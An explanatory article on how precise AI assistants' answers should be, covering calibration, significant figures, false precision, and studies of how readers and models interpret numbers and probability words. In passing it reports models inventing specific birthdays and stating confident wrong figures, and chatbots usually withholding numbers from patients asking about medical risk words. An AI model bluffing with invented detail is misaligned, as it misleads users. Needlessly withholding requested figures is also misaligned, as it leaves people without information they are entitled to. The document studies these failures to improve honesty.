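# How precise an AI assistant's answer should be, and how to avoid false precision

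## Precision, accuracy and confidence in an answer

When an AI assistant answers a question with a date, a quantity or a place, it has to choose how precise to be. For example, it could answer "When was Amelia Earhart born?" with "24 July 1897", "1897", "the 1890s" or "the nineteenth century". These answers differ in grain, which is how finely an answer divides the possibilities. "24 July 1897" specifies a single day, while "the nineteenth century" covers about 36,500 days. Researchers more often call this granularity, which *Granuscore* (2026), a paper on measuring it in text, describes as how coarsely or finely a text expresses information.

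Each coarser answer follows from the finer ones. Anyone born on 24 July 1897 was born in 1897, and anyone born in 1897 was born in the 1890s. A coarser answer therefore cannot be false while the finer one is true, though the reverse happens easily. In the notation of probability:

P(24 July 1897) ≤ P(1897) ≤ P(the 1890s) ≤ P(the nineteenth century)

The ordering holds whatever evidence one has about Earhart. The coarser answer is less informative, meaning that it narrows down the possibilities less. "The nineteenth century" is hard to get wrong, but it is of little use to most people who would ask.

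Accuracy is whether an answer is true or, for a number, how close it is to the true value. It is separate from precision, as Earhart's birth date shows. This Day in Aviation's *Amelia Mary Earhart (24 July 1897– )* gives the usual date, July 24, 1897. DocsTeach, a site of historical documents for teachers, gives July 24, 1898. Both dates are exact to the day, and at most one is right. A reader of the aviation site pointed out that the pilot's licence pictured there also gives 1898, and the site's writer replied that sources list both years and that no official birth document had turned up. Which of the four answers are true depends on which date is right.

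| Answer | Days it leaves open | If the birth fell on 24 July 1897 | If it fell on 24 July 1898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 1897 | 1 | true | false |
| 1897 | 365 | true | false |
| the 1890s | 3,652 | true | true |
| the nineteenth century | 36,524 | true | true |

An assistant that copied its date from either page would have a full, sourced date that could still be a year off.

### Confidence and calibration

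Confidence is the probability that a person or a model assigns to an answer being true. It depends on how precise the answer is, so a model can have different levels of confidence in different answers to the same question. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) illustrates this with Earhart's birth, where a model may be uncertain of the exact date but confident of the month or year. With invented numbers, it might be 40% confident of the date, 85% of the year and 98% of the decade. Confidence may stay the same as the answer gets less precise, but if it falls, the model's estimates are inconsistent.

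Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are true. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence. It is well calibrated if 80 are true, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 60 are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference, mean stated confidence minus accuracy, the calibration gap.

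However, mean confidence can match accuracy even when the individual confidence figures are worthless. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in half of its 100 answers and 50% in the rest, and gets 35 right in each half. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, but an answer marked 90% was no more likely to be right than one marked 50%. For their main ranking, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score, which does reflect such failures. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. On their 200 four-choice questions, guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would give an expected score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models they tested did worse than that, including some with reasonable accuracy. Their other headline finding is that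 the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the difference was tiny. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, at 82.7%, and its Brier score equals that of the top-ranked Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places (0.103).

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it outputs. Suppose an assistant always gives full birth dates, marks each one "10% confident", and is right 10 times in 100. It is perfectly calibrated, but 90 of every 100 dates are wrong. If it has the year right 85 times in 100, giving only the year would reduce those 90 errors to 15.

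### What a written number implies

Precision has another meaning in the science of measurement. JCGM's *2.15 measurement precision*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines it as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree, usually expressed as a standard deviation or a similar measure of scatter. A kitchen scale that reads 512 g, 512 g and 513 g for a 500 g bag is precise in that sense but inaccurate. From here on, precision means how specific a statement is, regardless of whether it involves repeated measurement, so "24 July 1897" is more precise than "1897".

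The convention of significant figures connects the two senses, because scientists use the number of digits they write to show how good a measurement is. Significant figures are the digits that carry real information about the quantity. Unless the writer states a margin, the implied error is half a unit in the last place written. A length of 114.8 mm implies a value between 114.75 and 114.85 mm, while 115 mm implies one between 114.5 and 115.5 mm, a range ten times as wide. Someone using a ruler marked in millimetres would read the 114 from the marks and estimate the 8 by eye. Final zeros can be ambiguous. "8,000 m" could be accurate to the metre or rounded to the nearest thousand, so the writer has to put "8.0 km" or "8.000 km" to make the precision clear.

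Laboratories use a result's uncertainty to decide how many digits to report. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, has them round the uncertainty to two significant digits and then round the result to the same decimal place. A computed length of 114.8273 mm with an uncertainty of 0.4321 mm becomes 114.83 ± 0.43 mm. Without the "± 0.43", the convention implies an error of 0.005 mm, which is 86 times too small. AI assistants often give numbers in chat replies without an uncertainty, so readers can judge the precision only from the digits.

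An answer should keep as many digits as will neither sacrifice nor exaggerate its accuracy, as Missouri S&T's *Rules for Conversion and Rounding* recommends. Exaggerating accuracy produces false precision, which is detail that looks supported by the evidence but isn't. Rounding too much can remove detail the reader needs, as when someone cutting a shelf is told "about 10 cm" instead of 114.8 mm.

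### Where a model's digits come from

No rule like the laboratory's limits the digits that a language model produces. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues, and it composes a reply by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Biographies contain full dates and reports contain exact figures, so a full date is a likely continuation of "She was born on", whether or not the model has learned the right one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't work out an arbitrary date that way. The research paper behind that account, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and a month, and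 only if known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The paper notes that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

Asking a model the same question several times can show which parts of its answer are stable. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born and got "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". The day and month vary, but the year is the same each time, and it is correct. The three birthdays given for Kalai have no month or season in common, so they don't support even a less precise date.

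Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, turn this into a rule for making training examples about the births and deaths of well-known people. They sample 20 replies to each question and keep the most precise value that at least 16 of them support. If the replies contain usable values but none reaches 16, the training answer becomes "I don't know". In a much cruder test, they shortened the exact dates given by a small model, Ministral 3 3B, to the year alone. The share of correct answers rose from 38% to 75%, so a large share of the answers previously counted as wrong had the right year but the wrong day or month.

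Samples can agree and still be wrong, however, just as the kitchen scale can read 512 g every time for a bag that weighs something else. A model trained mostly on pages that wrongly give Earhart's birth year as 1898 could answer 1898 in all twenty samples. Ellinger and Groh therefore use agreement to set how precise a training answer should be, and outside references to judge whether answers are correct.

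### The choices open to an assistant

Faced with the Earhart question, an assistant can do any of the following:

- give an exact answer: "24 July 1897"
- give a coarser answer: "1897" or "the 1890s"
- give a range, with a lower and an upper bound: "between 1896 and 1899"
- hedge: "probably 24 July 1897"
- abstain, which means giving no answer: "I don't know"
- ask a question back: "Do you need the exact date, or will the year do?"

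Some of these overlap. "The 1890s" is in effect a range with ends fixed by the calendar, whereas an assistant can set the ends of other ranges to fit its evidence. Any fair way of scoring ranges has to penalise both misses and needless width. Abstention can also count as the least specific answer. Goren and colleagues build a series of less and less specific versions of each doubtful claim, ending with no claim at all.

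A hedge, by contrast, lowers the stated confidence without changing the precision. Ellinger and Groh object that this can hide where the doubt lies. They give the example of a birth date for Einstein, "probably March 10, 1879" (the correct day is the 14th). A reader can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. "1879, probably in March" would have shown where the doubt lies, so combining a hedge with a less precise answer works better than the objection might suggest.

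Abstention prevents errors, sometimes a great many. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports these results for two of its models:

| Model | No specific answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model but makes nearly three times as many errors. The tally has no separate category for answers that are true but less precise than requested. If a model is sure that a date falls in 1897 but unsure of the day, answering "I don't know" avoids an error but also leaves out the year.

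### What the evidence supports and what the user can use

How precise an answer should be depends on how much precision the evidence supports and how much the user can use. Evidence here means any information the assistant can draw on, whether from training, a web page or figures the user has pasted in.

In ordinary speech, people often answer less precisely than their knowledge allows. Yona and colleagues observe that people fit the precision of an answer to what they know. For example, a parent will give a child's full date of birth, while someone asked about a celebrity may offer only the year or the decade. But the same parent, asked the child's age at a ticket desk, says "six", because the clerk is looking up a price and the exact date of birth wouldn't change it.

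The precision a user needs in Earhart's birth date also depends on what it is for. A teacher placing aviators on a classroom timeline by decade needs only "the 1890s". The day would be excess precision, detail that is supported but makes no difference to what the teacher does. Someone working out Earhart's age at her disappearance on 2 July 1937 needs the full date, because "1897" alone leaves the age at 39 or 40. The full date gives 39, or 38 if the licence was right about 1898. Since the sources disagree about the date this user needs, a good reply would be "39, or 38 by the sources that have 1898". Decision theorists use "value of information" for the gain a person can expect from learning such a detail before acting.

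How precise an answer the evidence supports and how precise an answer the user needs are separate questions. Strong evidence for the day doesn't mean the teacher needs it, and the other user's need for the day doesn't improve the evidence. Research on language models has mostly focused on the evidence. Ellinger and Groh, for instance, score a correct answer by how much it narrows down the possibilities and deduct a fixed penalty for a wrong one. They acknowledge that this ignores how the value of information varies with context. Their method gives "1897" the same credit whether the user is filling in a timeline or working out an age.

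## When an answer is more precise than its evidence

An answer is falsely precise if the evidence doesn't support its finest detail and a reader would assume it does.

A quick way to check whether an answer is more precise than its evidence is to ask whether the evidence could distinguish the stated value from nearby ones. Someone who has read Amelia Earhart's pilot's licence can give her birthday as 24 July rather than 25 July, because the licence includes the day. If someone only remembers that she was born in a summer in the 1890s, any day they name is a guess.

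The second condition matters because people can state unsupported digits openly. A laboratory that reports 114.83 ± 0.43 mm can't tell 114.83 from 114.84, but the ± 0.43 makes that clear. An assistant that invents a birthday for a character in a short story misleads nobody, even though it has no evidence for the date.

Neither condition depends on whether the answer is true, so false precision is different from error. If a model has evidence only that someone was born in 1897 and picks the day at random, it will be right about once in 365 tries, but even the correct answer is falsely precise because the model had no evidence for the day. A person who has seen only Earhart's licence and reports her birth date as 24 July 1898 may well be a year out, but that is an ordinary error from a bad source, because the licence did specify a day. A test that only marks answers right or wrong will therefore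 miss false precision whenever a guess happens to be correct.

Excess precision is detail that the evidence supports but the user doesn't need. Suppose a user asks whether a novel will last a six-hour flight, and the assistant runs a program to count the words in the file and answers "88,412 words". The count is correct, but the user wanted to hear "about six hours at a normal reading speed". Some writers use "excess precision" to mean false precision, which hides a practical difference, since better evidence fixes false precision but wouldn't make the word count any more useful.

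Psychologists also use the term overprecision, which means being too sure that you know the truth. They usually measure it by asking people for ranges. If someone's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, the ranges are too narrow. Detecting overprecision takes many answers with a stated confidence, but a single figure with no stated confidence can be falsely precise.

### The population of Paraguay

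OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), its public description of how its models should behave, contains an example that is harder to judge than it looks. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The compliant answer, given after a web search, is "approximately 6,972,807" as of 8 January 2025, credited to the statistics website Worldometer and, through it, the United Nations. The violating answer gives the current population as 6,109,644, according to the 2022 census. OpenAI objects that this information is probably out of date.

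The two figures are 863,163 apart, about an eighth of the larger one. Population growth since the 2022 census explains only about a quarter of that gap. Worldometer's *Paraguay Population (LIVE)* gives the UN's estimate for mid-2022 as 6,760,464, so on the UN's numbers the country had grown by 212,343 people by January 2025. The other 650,820 is the difference between the UN's estimate and the census count for 2022 itself.

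| Figure for 2022 | People |
|---|---|
| Projection made in 2015 | 7,453,695 |
| UN estimate for the middle of the year | 6,760,464 |
| Census, final total | 6,109,903 |
| Census, preliminary total | 6,109,644 |

Paraguay has long had trouble counting its people. *Proyección de la Población por Sexo y Edad, según Departamento, 2000-2025*, from the UN's economic commission for Latin America (CEPAL), estimates that the 2012 census counted little more than 4.8 million of about 6.4 million people. The 6.4 million figure now looks doubtful too, because the UN's current series has 5.7 million people in 2010 and 6.2 million in 2015. MercoPress' *Paraguay's population below 2015 projections, census shows* (2023) gives a 2015 projection and a preliminary census total that differ by more than 1.3 million. The finance minister responded that the government would have to "plan for a new Paraguay", according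 to Salisbury's *Why Governments Can't Count*.

The census total is also partly an estimate. According to City Population, a website that collects census results, the 2022 figures include an adjustment for people the census missed. The final total, in the national statistics institute's *Resultados finales del Censo Nacional de Población y Viviendas 2022* (2024), is 259 higher than the preliminary one in OpenAI's example.

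The evidence for the exact digits in 6,972,807 is even weaker. Worldometer describes its counter as a continuously updated estimate that an algorithm produces from UN data. A straight line between the UN's values for mid-2024 and mid-2025 gives 6,973,070 for 8 January 2025, which is 263 more than the figure in the example, or roughly one day's growth. So the last three digits mostly reflect the date and don't come from a count of people.

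Paraguay had about 7.0 million people in January 2025 if the UN is right, but about 6.3 million if the census is right and the population has since grown at the UN's rate, so even the first digit is in doubt. A reply that fitted the evidence would be "somewhere between 6.3 and 7 million, because the 2022 census count was well below the UN's estimates". *Paraguay Population 2025*, from the UN's population fund (UNFPA), gives 7,000,000. That drops the spurious digits, but a reader still wouldn't learn that the census count was lower.

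Both answers in OpenAI's example name a source, which changes what the number describes. "Worldometer's counter read 6,972,807 on 8 January 2025" is a claim about a web page and can be true to the last digit, while "Paraguay has about 6,972,807 people" is a claim about a country. The compliant answer makes the claim about the country and names the source in a second sentence, which someone copying the number into a school essay may well leave out.

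Exact digits from a source can be useful if they help the user find the same number again. These digits don't, because the counter goes up by about 230 people a day, and by 14 April 2026 it stood at 7,078,170. The main problem with OpenAI's bad answer is the word "currently". A census total is much better suited to exact quotation. "The final total of the 2022 census was 6,109,903" is fully supported, and anyone can look it up.

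In fairness to OpenAI, the example appears under a heading about browsing for information and is meant to get the assistant to look things up. The same part of the document has a sensible rule for numbers. When the assistant is uncertain about a quantity, it should use words like "about" with round numbers, and it can give a range. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, for example, OpenAI accepts "over 100" or "100-150" but rejects "127". By that standard, "approximately 6,972,807" should be rounded, even though it includes "approximately". Rounding matters more because OpenAI also wants the assistant to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless asked.

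OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The summaries of those revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention the Paraguay example, but the August summary lists a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and some unspecified small changes. The wording above is from the October 2025 version and may no longer be current.

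An assistant that finds only one source may not learn that others disagree. Salisbury describes two estimates of the number of children under five in Ganjuwa, in northern Nigeria. Both draw on satellite images, but one is about 160,000 and the other about 75,000. An assistant that copied either number down to the last child would be passing on its source's false precision.

### Digits that come from arithmetic

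Converting units can also add unsupported digits, even when nobody is guessing. Suppose a user says that a village is about 10 miles away and the assistant converts this to 16.09 km. The conversion is right, since a mile is exactly 1.609344 km. But "about 10 miles" could easily mean 9.5 to 10.5 miles, which is 15.3 to 16.9 km, while "16.09 km" implies an error of no more than 5 metres. "About 16 km" is a better answer, though even that may be a little too precise if the user was rounding to the nearest five miles, since the village could then be 12 to 20 km away.

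If the 10 miles is the length of a measured road race, however, 16.09 km is fine. The digits are the same in both cases, so readers can't spot the problem from the answer alone.

False precision also carries over into later steps. At 5 km an hour, 16.09 km takes 3 hours and 13 minutes, and a walker given that answer could reasonably assume that somebody had measured the route. The assistant should round only the final answer, to "a bit over three hours", because rounding at every step would add more errors.

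Multiplying several rough inputs usually gives a result that is rougher than any of them. Suppose someone is buying soft drinks for a party, and the assistant multiplies 120 guests by 3.5 drinks each by 0.18 litres per drink to get 75.6 litres. Say that each input is uncertain by 20%, meaning that its standard deviation is 20% of its value, and that the three errors are independent. To a good approximation, the relative uncertainty of a product is the square root of the sum of the squares:

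√(0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20²) = √0.12 ≈ 0.35

The total is therefore uncertain by roughly 35%. (The exact formula, √(1.04³ − 1), gives 35.3% instead of 34.6%.) This is less than the 60% you would get by adding the three uncertainties, because an overestimate of the number of guests will often be partly offset by an underestimate of how much they drink. Since 35% of 75.6 is about 26 litres, the party might need anything from 49 to 102 litres, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the true amount lies outside that range. The ".6" in 75.6 is therefore meaningless, and the "5" is nearly so.

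Even if the assistant looks up the exact size of the glasses, the other two inputs still leave the total uncertain by 28% (√0.08). The assumption that the errors are independent matters more. If the assistant has the wrong sort of party in mind, it may overestimate the number of guests, the drinks per guest and the size of the glasses together. If each is 20% too high, the total is 73% too high (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

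Some answers have no useful rounded version. OpenAI gives the example of a user asking for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a text, and changing one letter gives a completely different string. A model that hasn't memorised the hash and can't run the program has no grounds for any of the 32 characters. An approximate hash would be useless, so the compliant answer is to admit not knowing and recommend a tool.

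### Numbers with nothing to measure

No amount of evidence could support the number in "90% of the difficulty in writing is getting started", because writing difficulty has no unit. But hardly anyone who hears the sentence thinks somebody ran a study. Most people take it to mean "most of the difficulty", so the second condition isn't met. Changing the number to 87% would make it sound like a finding, although the evidence would be no different.

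An assistant risks false precision whenever a user asks it to rate something. If it gives an essay 87 out of 100 under a marking scheme, with points for argument, sources and so on, the number has a basis. Without a scheme, the assistant would struggle to explain why the essay didn't get 86. It would claim less and help the writer more by saying that the essay is good but the ending is weak.

### What tests of language models have found

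The available tests measure false precision indirectly, by comparing how precise a model's answers are with how often they are right. A direct measurement would have to establish both what the model's evidence supported and how readers interpreted its answers.

In 2024, Yona and colleagues built a data set for this called GRANOLA-EQ. It extends EntityQuestions, an existing set of factual questions, by giving each question a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific. A language model wrote the lists. Ellinger and Groh quote the list for "Who is the author of *The Golden Gate*?", which runs from "Alistair MacLean" to "a Scottish novelist" to "a novelist". Their cleaned version of the data set has 10,038 questions about 16 kinds of fact, and most questions have two or three acceptable answers.

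A conventional test would mark "a Scottish novelist" wrong. The longer lists count it as correct, so the marking can distinguish partial knowledge from none. Yona and colleagues found that models answering in the usual way tended to give very specific answers that were often wrong. When the models instead gave what several sampled replies had in common, accuracy under the new marking rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, which shows that their usual answers had understated their knowledge.

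Some of the extra accuracy comes from answers so coarse that they are hard to get wrong, such as "a novelist" in reply to almost any question about who wrote a novel. Yona and colleagues therefore also score informativeness, giving less credit for coarser answers. The steps in the lists are also uneven, because the language model that wrote them set the number of levels for each question. "England" appears 487 times, often as a coarse answer but sometimes as a finer one.

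GRANOLA-EQ works only for questions that already have such a list. *Granuscore* offers a way to measure the grain of any text. It relies on WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific, and works roughly as follows:

1. The software picks out the phrases that refer to something, such as "Tony Hawk" or "San Diego".
2. A language model trained on WordNet places each phrase inside a ball, with general terms near the centre and specific ones near the edge. The distance from the centre is the main clue to how fine the phrase is.
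3. The software also compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference terms. Decision trees trained on GRANOLA-EQ combine all these clues into one number.
4. That number becomes a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns, so low scores are fine and high scores are coarse. A sentence gets the average score of its phrases.

One method of scoring how specific an answer is gives 29.32 to "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego", 54.77 to "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" and 81.60 to "A sportsman was born in the United States", with lower scores for more specific answers. The second decimal place is hard to justify, because a hundredth of a point corresponds to about 12 nouns and the method orders answers to different questions correctly only 84% of the time. It orders answers to the same question correctly 89% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini, a language model given a few examples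 of the task.

Granuscore does worse on replies written by models. In a later paper, Ellinger and Groh, who also worked on Granuscore, had people judge which of two model answers was finer. On the 162 pairs that people could put in order, Granuscore's agreement with the human judgements was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting words gave 0.38, and combining the two gave 0.48.

With that caution, the *Granuscore* paper also has results for 16,689 questions from four tests. The models were three sizes of Qwen3, OLMo 3 7B and DeepSeek V3.2. The paper's count of six models includes one of the Qwen models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Tests with finer reference answers, the answers that count as correct, were harder. Average accuracy was 5% on FACTS Parametric, 8% on SimpleQA, 30% on SQuAD and 43% on TruthfulQA. The average scores, where lower means finer, were:

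| | Model was right | Model was wrong | Model gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Model's reply | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |

The wrong replies were only 3.6 points finer than the right ones, and the questions that models got wrong called for much finer answers. The difference is therefore weak evidence that models give more detail than they know. Relative to the reference answers, the wrong replies were coarser by 20 points, compared with 10 for the right replies.

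The paper's explanation is that models often keep to the level of detail in the question instead of adjusting it to their confidence. That may be right, but another possibility is that replies in full sentences repeat words from the question, which would pull their scores towards the question's score regardless of the model's knowledge. The difference between reply and reference is also a weak predictor of failure, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models.

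Dates give clearer evidence because everyone agrees on how days, months and years fit together. When Ellinger and Groh cut Ministral's dates to the year, nearly twice as many answers were correct. That increase is close to a direct count of unsupported detail, although it covers only one small model and one kind of question.

Quantities need another method, because a hierarchy of nouns gives no obvious order for "6,972,807" and "7 million". One option is to compare the place value of the last digit in an answer with the assistant's typical error on cases where the truth is known. Suppose an assistant estimates calories from photographs of meals, and its estimates are off by 150 kcal on average for meals that somebody has weighed. An answer of "487 kcal" would then have at least one digit too many, and even "about 500" would need a warning that the true figure could easily be 350 or 650.

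## What exact and round numbers tell the reader

If a friend says that a flat is 20 minutes from the station, most people hear "roughly 20" and don't complain when the walk takes 22. If the friend says 22 minutes, they assume that someone timed the walk or looked it up. Listeners use the precision of a number to infer how the speaker got it.

The linguist Peter Lasersohn wrote about loose speech, such as saying "the guests came at eight" when they came at three minutes past. The statement is strictly false, but close enough to the truth for the conversation. Lasersohn calls the set of close-enough alternatives a "pragmatic halo". Its size depends on what the conversation is for, so "eight o'clock" allows more leeway for a dinner than for a train. Words like "exactly" shrink the halo.

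Manfred Krifka's work explains why round numbers in particular get the loose reading. People can report the same measurement on a coarse scale (10, 20, 30 minutes) or a fine one (20, 21, 22). "22" exists only on the fine scale, so a listener who hears it knows which scale the speaker is using. "20" exists on both, but the coarse scale is usually the better guess. Suppose that the true walking time is equally likely to be any whole number of minutes from 1 to 100, and that half of all speakers round to the nearest ten while the other half give the exact minute. A speaker who rounds says "20" for ten different times, and an exact speaker says it for only one. So the chance that someone who says "20" is rounding is:

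(½ × 10/100) ÷ (½ × 10/100 + ½ × 1/100) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

Whether a number is round depends on the unit. Eighteen months is round because it is a year and a half, while 18 km is not especially round.

This reasoning works only if speakers choose their digits to match what they know, which people do to some extent. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and the people who made them were more confident. The number of digits also held some information that people's confidence ratings did not. A reader therefore has some reason to trust an exact figure from a person. Trusting one from a language model is riskier, because its digits may not reflect the information it has.

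### Experiments on precision and trust

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested how people react to exact figures in two experiments published in 2014. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes the first, in which volunteers read other people's supposed answers to geography questions. Some answers had two decimal places ("20.85 miles") and others were whole numbers ("21 miles"). The volunteers thought the people who gave more digits were more confident.

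The second experiment copied the television game *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants guess prices with help from the audience. Some audience members suggested figures ending in zero, such as $60, and others suggested figures like $63. When players chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, they preferred the ones who had given exact figures, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*.

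Players in the game had little to go on except the digits, so the experiment is good evidence that digits alone can influence whom people listen to. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because their answers usually come with reasons and sometimes with sources, which may matter much more than a last digit. The players were also choosing between advisers, whereas a chatbot user normally has only one, so their preference for the person who said $63 doesn't show how much they would have relied on that figure if it had been the only one they were given.

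Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that advisers who give exact figures also need to be accurate, because some research in legal psychology suggests that people become more sceptical of a speaker who is confident and wrong. Such scepticism might protect chatbot users if they often caught the errors, but someone who reads that Paraguay has 6,972,807 people is unlikely to find out that the census suggests a figure several hundred thousand lower.

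*When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021), a paper in a marketing journal, reports the experiments closest to the chatbot case. In five studies, people rated information from an AI more highly, and were more inclined to act on it, when its numbers were precise. Three of the studies support the explanation that precise numbers increased trust, which in turn improved the ratings. The size of the effect also depended on the accuracy of the AI's information and the quality of the recommended products, so people weren't responding to precision alone. Kim and colleagues were interested in how marketers could get consumers to accept AI recommendations, and they published before ChatGPT existed. Their results show that the effect isn't limited to human advisers, but they don't show how it works in a long conversation where the user can question the answers.

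Some readers may trust an exact number less than a round one. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* describes experiments in which people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify it, while less reflective people took it as a sign of expertise. The forecasters stated their confidence openly, so the result may not apply when readers have to infer confidence from the digits. In the same experiments, forecasters who varied their confidence from one prediction to the next could seem more expert, even if their average confidence was lower. An assistant that gives exact figures only when it has good grounds for them might also seem more expert, though nobody seems to have tested this.

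Exact digits probably mislead chatbot users, but the size of the effect is unknown. The evidence comes from experiments with human advisers and older AI recommendations. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the effect directly by showing people the same chatbot answer with different numbers of digits and asking how far off they thought it might be.

### Words in place of numbers

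An assistant could avoid misleading digits by using words such as "rare" or "likely", but words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how their written report gave it "a fair chance". The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but President Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

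Medicine has tried to fix the problem by defining its terms. Under the European Commission's guidance for drug labels, a "rare" side effect affects up to 1 in 1,000 people and a "common" one affects up to 1 in 10, according to VUMC News (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, January 2026). Most patients don't know these definitions. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, includes an experiment with 120 people taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put the risk at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those given the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%.

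Chatbots don't reliably correct the misunderstanding. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (JAMA Network Open), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) wrote questions in the style of patients asking what such words meant, and put 800 of them to each of four models in March 2025. When the questions included no special instructions, ChatGPT-4o gave no number 93.5% of the time, Gemini 2.0 93.0%, Grok 2.0 76.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30.9%. Patients generally say they want numbers, but anxious wording multiplied the odds of getting none by 4.6, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.3.

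In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues required the models to give a single percentage. These are the averages for mild conditions and calm questions, next to the official definitions and the average reading from earlier studies of people:

| Word | European Commission | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
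| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% |

Even Grok's figure for "rare" is 16 times the official upper limit. For "common", Grok and Claude were nearer to the official limit of 10% than to the lay average of 58.7%, so Jackson and colleagues' conclusion that the models were closer to lay readers than to the guidance is too strong for that word. The answers also changed with the tone and severity of the question, which is more worrying. They shifted significantly in 33 of the 40 combinations of word and model, so an anxious patient and a calm one could get different numbers for the same word on the same leaflet.

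Those models are now old. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 general expressions from "impossible" to "certain", but not on "rare" or "common". The models put the words in the same order as people do, but mostly gave them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. However, the USC Information Sciences Institute's *When probably isn't enough* describes a study in which people and models often understood such words differently.

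If a model calls a 22% risk "unlikely" and the reader takes that to mean 16%, the reader will underestimate the risk even though the model's estimate was fine. Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models interpret such words consistently with how they use them. They gave each model a percentage, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what percentage that phrase meant. The two percentages differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.7 for the small Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of about 25 points, and rounding to the nearest ten only about 2.5. "About 20%" therefore preserves more of an estimate than "unlikely" does, even when the same model chooses and interprets the word.

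An assistant explaining a leaflet should give the official number along with the leaflet's word for it, as in "common, which here means between 1 and 10 people in 100".

### How much accuracy rounding costs

Rounding a number to show uncertainty loses less information than using words, and people already read round numbers as approximate. The main evidence against rounding comes from political forecasting. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave percentage probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

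The researchers then made the forecasts less precise to see how much accuracy they lost. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, for example, forecasts of 70% and 98% both become 83.3%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. They also tried the seven terms that US intelligence analysts now use, which have narrow bins at the ends of the scale and wider ones for "likely" and "unlikely". The average increases in the Brier score were:

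| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Seven equal bins (14 points wide) | Three bins (33 points) | Two bins (50 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

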